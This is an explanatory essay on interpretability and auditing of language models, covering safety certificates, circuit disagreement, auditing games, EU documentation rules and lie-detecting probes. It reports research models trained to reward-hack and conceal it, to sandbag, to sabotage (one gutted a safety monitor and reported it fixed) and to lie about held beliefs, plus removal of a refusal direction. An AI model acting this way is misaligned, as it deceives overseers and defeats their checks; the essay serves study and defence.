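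In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, for instance, autoencoders found the right plane but not the true features within it. On this account, that could be enough for steering but not for a precise edit. Joshi and colleagues present these as minimum requirements to investigate, and the weakest class that works in practice is still unknown.

### Explanations that nobody has thought of

One objection to the reply is that checking a claim under every fitting explanation seems to require a list of them. Méloux and colleagues had such a list for their tiny networks, but nobody has one for a language model, and the dangerous explanation may be one that researchers haven't found. In the poison example, we know about the password explanation only because the example includes it. If we hadn't known about the password explanation, both claims would have looked equally safe.

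A network may have an explanation that researchers haven't thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford raised this problem of unconceived alternatives for science in general. It's worse here because researchers tend to test the inputs they think of, and a hidden trigger is by definition one they didn't think of, so their tests may not point them to the missing explanation.

But the objection applies at least as strongly to the uniqueness requirement. To show that an explanation is the only one left, researchers would have to rule out every rival, including those nobody has thought of, rather than just the rivals under which a particular safety claim is false. In the poison example, they have to rule out the password explanation and others like it to support the claim, but can leave the order of the two checks unsettled.

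We can start from the safety claim, consider all the mechanisms that would make it false, and ask whether our tests could detect the one that is hardest to distinguish from the truth. This seems better than listing the explanations that fit.

### Distance to the nearest falsifier

He and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical theory. A claim in their theory has the form "this quantity is greater than that threshold". A certificate is a rule for deciding when to assert the claim, and it may assert a false one with probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism is. Let θ be the true mechanism, and let H be the set of mechanisms under which the claim is false. The researchers define the information distance between θ and H as

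$$D^* = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta' \in H}\ \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

Each a is a type of experiment, such as swapping a certain set of activations, and w<sub>a</sub> is the share of trials spent on it. P is the distribution of results. KL is a standard measure of how quickly data from the true mechanism build up evidence against another one, and is zero if the two give identical results. The "inf" picks the falsifying mechanism hardest to distinguish from the true one, and the "max" picks the mix of experiments best at distinguishing the two.

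The main theorem has three parts:

- If D* is zero, no certificate will assert the claim with probability greater than α, even with unlimited data.
- If D* is above zero, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.
- There are certificates that come arbitrarily close to this minimum as α shrinks, even if the experimenter knows nothing about the mechanism in advance.

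For example, a test might aim to certify, with an error probability of 5 percent, that swapping certain components produces the predicted answer more than 90 percent of the time. The theoretical minimum is about 290 trials if the true rate is 94 percent, and about 5,200 if it's 91 percent. The number of trials grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and 90 percent, so claims that are only just true take many trials to certify.

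In the poison example, suppose the model is harmless and we want to certify that its harm rate is below 0.001. The nearest falsifier is a model that does harm once in 1,000 inputs. Its information distance is about 0.001, so by the same formula we need about 3,000 random inputs. For a trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs, we would need about three billion. If the trigger never occurs among the inputs we can draw, the distance is zero and no amount of this testing will help.

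Looking inside two networks can make them easier to tell apart. He and colleagues built two small, noisy networks with four units each. In one, the units feed into each other, while in the other, the signal passes along a chain. The two networks behave identically if we set the input and read the output two steps later, so we can't tell them apart that way. But recording a single unit inside gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four trials.

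Partial access to a network can still leave its mechanism ambiguous. When one of the four units in a network went unrecorded, mechanisms with very different degrees of integration produced the same one-step recordings. In a related network with two hidden units, longer recordings revealed only the product of the two units' reliabilities, so different pairs with the same product were indistinguishable. Setting one hidden unit by hand removed that ambiguity.

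### What the experiments certified

He and colleagues also tested language models by swapping attention heads. On the Mary-and-John task, they compared GPT-2 with five models that differed from each other only in random seed. For each model, they took the 14 most influential heads and tried all 16,384 subsets to find the smallest one that, when swapped at the last word, produced the answer from the other prompt more than 90 percent of the time.

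GPT-2 needed three heads and the other five models needed two each, although all six got at least 98.9 percent of the answers right. In every model, only one set of that minimum size from the 14 heads worked. In the five models that needed two heads, only that pair worked out of all 10,296 possible pairs in the model.

This result is compatible with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which found many different circuits for the same task in GPT-2, because the two studies looked for different things. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* looked for sets of connections that could do the task alone, while the other study looked for the smallest set of heads that could transfer an answer at one word position. A sufficiently specific question can have a unique answer even if "how does GPT-2 do this task?" doesn't.

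The researchers then tried their method on seven newer models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the Mary-and-John task, naming capital cities, and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each live test, they wrote down a claim such as "at most three heads suffice" and predicted a range for the number of interventions needed to certify it. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number fell within the predicted range in 89 percent of cases.

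The common alternative is to measure a circuit's accuracy on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if the result is above the threshold. With 100 prompts, this method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time, and with 2,000 prompts, 16 percent of the time. The certificates accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 audits.

How hard a claim is to establish depends a lot on its logical form. To certify that some set of three heads suffices, researchers need to find only one such set, so non-identifiability (the existence of many valid circuits) is no obstacle to this kind of claim.

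Certifying that no smaller set of heads suffices requires ruling out every smaller set. He et al. ruled out single heads with about 1,000 interventions per model, and pairs with roughly 100,000 to 300,000. One model had 576 heads, which make 165,600 pairs, and each pair took two interventions to rule out. The same model has 31.7 million sets of three, which would take over 63 million interventions at the same rate.

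Many safety claims are hard to establish because they have to hold in every case. One example is enough to show that a model can be made to refuse, but to show that it can't be made to help with a poison, we have to rule out everything that might make it help.

The group's experiment on refusal illustrates the difference. Earlier research had suggested that refusals depend on a single direction in a model's activations. He and colleagues tested the five models that refused most harmful requests. Using 120 to 200 live queries per model, they certified that removing some direction would stop the model refusing more than 90 percent of those requests. Removing that direction reduced refusals from between 65 and 91 percent of harmful requests to at most 1.4 percent. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5 percent of harmless requests.

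This impressive result shows that a safety mechanism is easy to switch off. It doesn't show that a model with the direction intact will refuse in new situations, or that nothing else could stop it from refusing.

Each certificate also applies only to a particular source of prompts. On the Mary-and-John task in the GPT-2 models, the prompts came from 12 templates and 149 names. Researchers can use the theory to work out how many prompts they need from a given source, but not whether that source resembles the inputs the model will receive later. The first step in the argument for the uniqueness requirement therefore still matters, but it applies to any conclusion that goes beyond the tested inputs, including one drawn from a unique explanation.

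One way to reduce this gap is to test the model on deliberately altered inputs. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends changing the data so that the supposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should fail. If an explanation still predicts the model's behaviour after such a change, the result supports it over its most likely rivals, which would have predicted the behaviour wrongly.

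### Matching the evidence to the claim

Joshi and colleagues organize claims with a scheme from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality. His "ladder" has three levels, association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one level does not support claims at a higher one. They use refusals as an example:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
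|---|---|---|
| A probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations | Information about refusals is available in that layer | The layer computes the decision to refuse |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusals under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new attacks |
| For one prompt that got past the refusals, a certain change would have caused a refusal | That change would have worked for that prompt | It would work for other prompts |

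The view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision seems too pessimistic for some claims about networks. Nobody can give the same patient both a drug and no drug on the same morning, but a researcher can run a model on the same prompt twice, with and without a change to its activations. If the change is a specific list of numbers, the researcher can compute its effect. A claim about making the model "more honest" is harder to verify, because the researcher must also show that those numbers represent honesty and not something else.

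Joshi and colleagues also respond to people who think interpretability should be wholly practical. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks related to their ultimate goal and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there but fail at the real goal. They point out that edits to a model's knowledge can revert when somebody rephrases the question, and that probes can fail on new kinds of data.

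This is a demand for identifiability, but it is much weaker than the demand for uniqueness. It allows any number of explanations, as long as none passes the test but fails the goal. The reply has the same condition, so defenders of identifiability and pluralists are closer on this point than they seem.

### How often papers state their assumptions

A claim about a mechanism usually depends on assumptions as well as evidence. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state them, as economists are expected to when they claim that one thing causes another. For a circuit found by swapping activations, the assumptions include:

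- The circuit contains all the pathways that matter.
- The swaps don't activate pathways that are normally dormant.
- The score measures the behaviour that the claim is about.

Makelov and colleagues' copying network violates the assumption about dormant pathways, but a perfect score on the swaps did not reveal the violation. Lin and Liu summarize the problem as "Validation is not identification".

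They checked ten papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions informally. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three partly did this. The two that clearly distinguished them, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were about the failures of existing methods.

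In a larger check of 30 papers, two people again found no section dedicated to assumptions. They judged that 19 or 26 of the papers used a score in place of an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. This check is limited because the two readers saw only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. They were very unlikely to find a section on assumptions, which would normally be in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The first check did cover the main text, but one person did all the coding and the papers were not a random sample.

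Joshi and colleagues ran a similar pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, often because of words like "encodes" or phrases like "the circuit". They attribute this mainly to unsettled terminology and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, list their assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if they were false. They acknowledge that this could turn into boilerplate. But a clear list would at least help other researchers decide what to test. If one listed assumption is that no other pathway produces the behaviour, they can start by disabling the circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives.

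## Would two auditors of the same model report the same finding?

An audit of an AI model, like an audit of a company's books, needs findings that a second competent auditor would also report. The two auditors can use different methods, but they should reach the same conclusion. If one accountant finds a million pounds missing and another finds nothing wrong, neither report is much use until somebody works out why they differ.

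Two auditors can agree on a finding about behaviour, such as "this model recommends its maker's products when it shouldn't", while disagreeing about how the model does it. But if the finding is about the mechanism itself, such as "the late layers choose the name", auditors who extract different circuits may file contradictory reports.

### One model, 15,840 analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often such reports would differ. The study used GPT-2 and the Mary-and-John task, which researchers call indirect object identification. Mahale imagined analysts who all use the same software on the same model but choose different settings, each of which they could defend. There were seven choices to make:

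- what the search for a circuit tries to optimize (seven options)
- what replaces a component's signal when the analyst switches it off, for example zero or an average (seven)
- which altered prompts supply the replacement signal, if the method uses them (four)
- how to score a circuit (four)
- how high to set the pass mark (three)
- how to word the prompts (two)
- which random seed picks the sample of prompts (five)

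Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment. One of the seven search objectives crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations of options. No circuit reached the pass mark in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

A short program then turned each circuit into a statement that a company might file with a regulator. Each statement gave the circuit's size (small, medium or large) and where most of it lay (early, middle or late layers). Mahale didn't use a language model to write the statements, because its inconsistency would have added differences that didn't come from the circuits.

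### Flip rate and filability

The flip rate is the share of pairs of analyses that give different statements. If N is the number of analyses and n<sub>c</sub> is the number that give statement c, then:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Suppose ten auditors examine a model. Eight report "early layers" and two report "late layers". There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of auditors. The two agree in 8 × 7 + 2 × 1 = 58 of them, so the flip rate is 1 − 58/90, or about 36 percent.

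Mahale also proposes a rule for whether a statement is fit to file. Let π* be the share of analyses that give the commonest statement, and let α be the share of dissent that a regulator will tolerate. The evidence is "filable" if

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

If eight of ten auditors agree, π* is 0.8, so the evidence passes if the regulator tolerates 20 percent dissent and fails if the limit is 10 percent. A 20 percent limit is fairly lenient, since more than a third of the pairs of auditors in this example disagree.

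GPT-2's circuits failed by a wide margin. The flip rate was 73.2 percent, and the most common statement, which described a large circuit mostly in the early layers, covered only 41.1 percent of the analyses. The next most common, at 28.5 percent, described a small circuit mostly in the late layers. These two statements contradict each other about where GPT-2 does the task.

Agreeing on one setting in advance would not have solved the problem. If everyone had used the same scoring method, the flip rate would still have been 59.4 percent. Fixing any one of the other six choices instead would have left it above 70 percent.

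### How much of the disagreement is about size?

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing very large circuits with very small ones. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections got the same statement, which Mahale's counts imply was the "large, early" one. So most of the reports that pointed to the early layers described at least 15 percent of the model, and barely count as explanations because they cover so much of it.

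Reports of a large early circuit and a small late one may even be compatible. Most of the components involved could be in the early layers, while a few in later layers have the most influence on the output.

To remove the effect of size, Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The flip rate fell to 27.1 percent, still above the 20 percent threshold Mahale had set in advance for a problem. But this average includes the very large circuits, which never disagreed. Mahale's figures for each size imply a rate of about 45 percent without them.

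The circuits from the search do contain some information about the model. When Mahale compared random circuits of equal size in the same way, they disagreed more often, 38.2 percent of the time. Pairs of circuits from the search shared an average of 14 percent of their combined connections, about 45 times what chance would predict for circuits of median size, but the median pair shared only 4 percent.

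The headline number calls for caution for other reasons too. More than half the analyses (52.3 percent) produced no circuit. One scoring method lost 0.3 percent of its analyses and another lost 78 percent, so the first supplied about half the surviving circuits instead of the intended quarter. The study is also a single-author preprint about one task in one small model. Mahale has planned a repeat on a Pythia model, and says it isn't obvious whether agreement would be higher or lower in larger models.

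Mahale's own controls show that random circuits can pass the filability rule. Those with 1,000 or more connections touched every component in the model, so they all got the same statement and would pass with a perfect score. An audit needs repeatability, but it also needs a check that the method can tell a real mechanism from none, such as the comparison with randomized networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

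A company could also pass by reporting a vaguer finding. For example, "The model uses some of its attention heads" would hold under any choice of settings, but a regulator would learn nothing from it.

### Do the circuits at least behave alike?

Circuits with few connections in common may still do the same job, as they did in the Pythia copying experiments. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right and wrong. They agreed on 60 percent of prompts, but some agreement is bound to happen by luck. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 80 percent of the time will both be right on 64 percent of prompts and both be wrong on 4 percent, so they will agree on 68 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

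$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. Across Mahale's circuits, it was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated, and so can't be different forms of one mechanism.

That conclusion is too strong. The smallest circuits, with ten connections each, made up a third of the sample and were right only 51 percent of the time. Guessing randomly between two names would score about the same, and two random guessers would not agree more often than chance either. These circuits were probably kept because of their comprehensiveness score, which normally measures how much removing a circuit damages the model. A few connections can be important to the model without being able to do the task alone. By contrast, circuits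 that were right about 95 percent of the time agreed on 92 percent of prompts. Their low kappa means only that they made their few mistakes on different prompts.

The Pythia researchers kept the extraction method the same and varied the words in the prompts, and some of their best evidence came from swapping internal states inside the full model. Mahale instead varied the method and compared circuits that the software had cut out of the model. So GPT-2 may well have one mechanism for this task that the different settings capture badly. That would be good news for a scientist studying GPT-2, but little help to a company that has to choose which circuit to file.

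### Different questions, different answers

A pluralist can reply that the analysts were not all asking the same question. Setting a component's output to zero shows what happens when the component contributes nothing. Setting the output to its average shows what happens when the component still contributes something, but its contribution no longer depends on the prompt. Both experiments can be sound and give different answers, just as a patient's pulse differs at rest and after a flight of stairs.

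Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had already reported in 2024 that apparently minor choices could strongly affect a circuit's faithfulness score, so the score partly reflects the researcher's method. Mahale used the software they released.

An auditor can use the pluralist's reply only if the finding states the question it answers. A second auditor can repeat the test described in "Replacing these late connections with their average values makes the model choose the wrong name," whereas "The late layers choose the name" doesn't specify a test. The auditors also have to choose the question before they see the results, or they can keep changing the settings until they get the answer they want. Alternatively, they can report only what remains true under every defensible setting, as with safety claims that hold under every fitting explanation.

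The reply does not cover disagreements that remain when the question stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, looked for these in GPT-2 and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They used the Mary-and-John task, subject-verb agreement, and a task that requires naming a later year than the one in the prompt. For each task, they drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, with repeats allowed, and extracted a circuit from each set by the same method. This procedure, called bootstrapping, imitates the role of chance in which examples a researcher collects.

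The circuits from two sets shared an average of 56 percent of their combined connections. The overlap was about 80 percent when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or generated fresh ones. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrapping is above 80 percent. Circuits were less stable in the two Llama models than in GPT-2, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to audit much larger models.

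Part of the problem is that a connection's importance actually varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly in GPT-2, the typical spread across prompts was about half the average effect. With the faster approximations that most researchers use, the spread relative to the average effect was more than twice as large, and the spread often exceeded the average. A small change in the sample of prompts can then move a connection above or below the cutoff for inclusion.

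This instability differs from non-identifiability because more prompts might remove it. The group says the bootstrapping results could reflect either problem, so an auditor should try more prompts before concluding that the model has no single explanation. The overlap figure also counts every connection equally, so a core set of connections could stay the same while the less important ones change, and the figure would not show it.

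### Auditing games

Auditors do better when they look for a hidden behaviour instead of a circuit. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a secret behaviour and another group tries to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned reward hacking, which means pursuing whatever earns a high score in training instead of what the score was meant to encourage, and it had also been trained to conceal this. The teams could take different routes, and to agree they only had to name the same objective, not the same circuit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

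People can't repeat the same auditing game because they know the answer after the first round, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using four training methods for each behaviour, to make 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

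One behaviour was a bias against AI regulation. In the version easiest to audit, several unrelated tools led to the same finding. The last column below gives the share of pairs of runs in which both found the bias, calculated from the number of successes.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the bias | Pairs in which both runs found it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 | 0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 8 of 16 | 23% |
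| A second model that describes activations in words | 14 of 16 | 76% |
| Forcing the reply to begin with chosen words | 15 of 16 | 88% |
| Having the model continue plain text outside a chat | 15 of 16 | 88% |

The last two tools used another AI model to write a variety of prompts. These tools don't look inside the network, and the agent that used them had no theory of the mechanism. Tools of this kind also had the highest success rates across all 56 models, at 52 to 58 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for chatting alone.

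The average success rate was much lower, at 22 percent, for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. For these models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. The agent was also allowed a generous ten guesses per run. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

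In an auditing game at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two models that hid their abilities and three that did not. The team gave the other three odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditing team missed one of the two models that hid their abilities and wrongly accused all three of the others, so it judged only one of the five correctly. After a second round, in which it could retrain the models, it judged two correctly. Only one team did the auditing, so we can't tell from this game whether a second team would have made the same mistakes.

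Auditing worked better in an easier game at Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor read the agent's reports and some of the conversations, and correctly identified all five models within two hours. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide from an audit, and some of the evidence needed little interpretation. For example, when asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, one model made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists and reported that the monitor was fixed.

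The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The human found the other two by reading conversations that the agent had flagged as suspicious. So two audits based on the same evidence would have reached different conclusions because of bad summarizing, not because there were several possible mechanisms.

Interpretability tools can also give repeatable findings when the question is narrow. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes planting objectives in models, such as advertising an imaginary dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on whatever the features of ordinary reference models could not account for, then ranked the resulting features by how much more active they were on prompts that brought out the objective. The planted objective's feature ranked first in all six runs,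 with three random seeds for each of two model families. For Lunaria Mousse, the feature responded to phrases about the brand's mousse cakes. This is a good result given how much autoencoders usually vary with the seed. But the researchers already knew which prompts to compare, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not.

### Is agreement on the finding enough?

Two auditors may agree that a model sabotages code but disagree about the mechanism. Their agreement is enough for the company to delay the release. It doesn't help much if the company then retrains the model and wants to know whether the tendency is gone or has merely stopped showing up in tests.

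Agreement is also more valuable when the auditors have found something than when they have found nothing. Once one auditor suggests that a model is biased against AI regulation, anybody can test this by asking the model about regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues observed that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of it. In one case, autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the auditing agent failed to guess that the model was cheating on programming tests.

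When two auditors both find nothing, there is no hypothesis to check. If each has a 22 percent chance of finding a hidden behaviour, as in the hardest group of models, and their results are independent, both will miss it 61 percent of the time. If they share blind spots, the figure is higher. Auditors who use different methods are less likely to share blind spots, so using different methods helps here.

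### What European law asks for

Mahale's statements imitate the paperwork that the European Union's AI Act requires for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and education. Article 11, as amended in July 2026, requires technical documentation that shows the system complies with the law and gives authorities clear and comprehensive information for checking this. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

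The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, "as applicable to the relevant AI system". Mahale quotes two items that explanations of a model might help with: "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

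None of these passages mentions circuits. A provider could probably describe a system's general logic without identifying which layers do what, and a rejected job applicant is unlikely to want that detail. Mahale's result therefore doesn't rule out compliance with the Act, but a company that supported its filing with a circuit would be relying on evidence that another analyst might contradict. The filability rule is Mahale's proposal and not part of the law.

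Companies have some time to work this out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, a date the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For systems built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

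### Guidelines for auditors

Other professions have dealt with inconsistent reports by agreeing on standards, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers should do the same. Its main example is the dispute between Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues, whose conflicting explanations had both passed peer review. A third paper later found that each was partly right, but that their methods differed too much for the results to be compared directly. Anyone who had to make a decision before the third paper appeared would have had no good way to choose between the two explanations.

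Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work at any time. Much of this material already exists but is scattered across forum threads and private messages. Experts would turn the practices that prove useful into guidelines for auditors. The group's early examples include running the method on a random model, testing several kinds of prompt, and reporting cases where the explanation fails. Biologists have comparable minimum standards for reporting gene-activity experiments.

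Auditors following these guidelines would have caught some of the problems in Mahale's circuits, especially if they had to report how the result changed with the settings. But the guidelines might not have specified which setting to use. The proposal is untested, and Lan and colleagues warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be poor. They want the guidelines to stay minimal and open to revision, and they don't think anyone should rely on an auditing system until people have tried it in practice.

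They also propose recording which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each finding depends on. If researchers later discovered that a method of switching off components was misleading, auditors could look up every finding that relied on it.

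## Does detecting deception require knowing how the model deceives?

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model is lying may be able to ignore its circuits. A deception detector only has to sort deceptive replies from honest ones, while an explanation of deception has to describe the steps that produce them. Two detectors can use different signals and both work, so it hardly matters that neither is unique.

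That holds as long as the detectors agree. They may disagree on kinds of deception that were absent from their training and test data, and those are the cases safety researchers worry about most.

### How a probe works

The usual detector is a probe. To train one, researchers collect replies that they have labelled honest or deceptive, and record the model's activations at one layer for each reply. They then fit a weight for every activation, so that deceptive replies get high scores and honest ones get low scores:

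$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a fixed offset. Any reply that scores above a chosen threshold counts as deceptive. The formula doesn't describe the steps by which the model comes to lie.

The best-known example is a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They showed a model simple facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and trained the probe to tell the two apart. They set the threshold so that about 1 percent of replies to everyday requests would trigger a false alarm, and reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the published code. The code calculated the threshold from the scores of individual words pooled across all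 the everyday replies, instead of from each reply's average score. With that corrected, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive replies in a set of role-playing scenarios.

Because results depend so much on the threshold, researchers often report AUROC, which doesn't require choosing one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest replies higher than deceptive ones.

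### Why many probes fit the same data

Suppose a probe can read only two features. The first, x₁, is 1 if a statement contradicts the answer the model normally gives. The second, x₂, is 1 if the model is playing a character. The training set contains honest replies from the ordinary assistant and lies told in character. Probe A uses only x₁, probe B uses only x₂, and both have a threshold of 0.5.

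| Reply | x₁ | x₂ | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: honest, out of character | 0 | 0 | Honest | Honest |
| Training: lie, in character | 1 | 1 | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| New: lie, out of character | 1 | 0 | Deceptive | Honest |
| New: truth, in character | 0 | 1 | Honest | Deceptive |

Both probes are perfect on the training set, and would still be perfect if it had a million more replies of the same two kinds. There are also infinitely many probes in between:

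$$\text{score} = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

The honest training replies score 0 and the training lies score 1, whatever the value of a. But a lie told out of character scores a, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A training method that penalizes large weights would give the two features equal weight, making a = 0.5 and putting that lie exactly on the threshold.

A layer of a language model has thousands of activations, so there is far more room for different probes to fit the same training replies. If v is a list of weights for which v · h = 0 on every training reply, then (w + v) · h = w · h on all of them, so the probes w and w + v give identical training scores. They can still score a new reply differently. In the example, one labelled lie told out of character would rule out probe B.

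In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that real probes behave in much the same way. They had three models play characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected answers that contradicted what the models say as ordinary assistants. In the first test, the false answers followed a prompt that set up the character and the true answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the second test, both kinds of answer followed the character prompt.

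A third test separated truth from obedience. It asked for a sum such as 7 + 6 and told the model to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, 13, came in round brackets and the false answer, 11, in square ones. These are the AUROC scores on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an order to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
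| Stories in which a character has a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same kind of facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first five probes have nearly the same results in the first column but very different results in the second. In the third, all five rank the true answer as the more deceptive one, apparently because it breaks the formatting rule.

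The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training set includes questions that the model has been ordered to get wrong, each supplied with a true answer, which disobeys the order, and a false answer, which obeys it. This is equivalent to adding the missing lie to the two-feature example. The perfect score in the third column is expected, since they designed the training set with that problem in mind, but the 0.976 in the second is a real improvement.

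This repair did not require finding a deception circuit, but it did require guessing what the older probes were tracking, and there may be other misleading correlates left to guess. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the group's tests for such correlates, including the one with brackets, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

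### The case that no mechanism is needed

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the research organization FAR.AI, gives a reason to expect simple probes to work. A model could learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But a model that deceives only when it expects to get away with it, and stays consistent across many situations, probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth. If so, a probe can look for that representation even if nobody knows how the model uses it.

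Some of the evidence is encouraging. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested four detectors on 31 models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They gave the models trivia questions along with one of 64 prompts that induced lying, for reasons such as pressure, role play and plain instruction. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it lets through, and the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median of 0.84.

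Different models may also have something in common when they deceive. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on Qwen models could detect deception in two other families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Activations from different models aren't directly comparable, so the method describes each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference examples. The probe also worked for other ways of eliciting a lie and for other languages, although *Rift* calls the shared pattern only partly independent of the model and the format.

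Evidence about commercial models is harder to find. Cooney and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which probes like Goldowsky-Dill's performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The FAR.AI team thinks AI companies may have internal results on how well their monitoring works at scale, and asks them to publish these.

### Models trained to lie

Prompted lies are convenient for testing, but the lies that worry people would come from a model's training. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to keep secrets. One family of models was trained to assume that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny assuming it. When a user asked one of these models to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. When the user asked whether it thought she was male or female, its private reasoning stated that it knew and should deny it, and it then replied that it had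 no information about that.

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier that asks unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Guessing would score 0.50. A fourth detector, a language model that read the models' private reasoning, reached 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the group had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models held the beliefs they denied.

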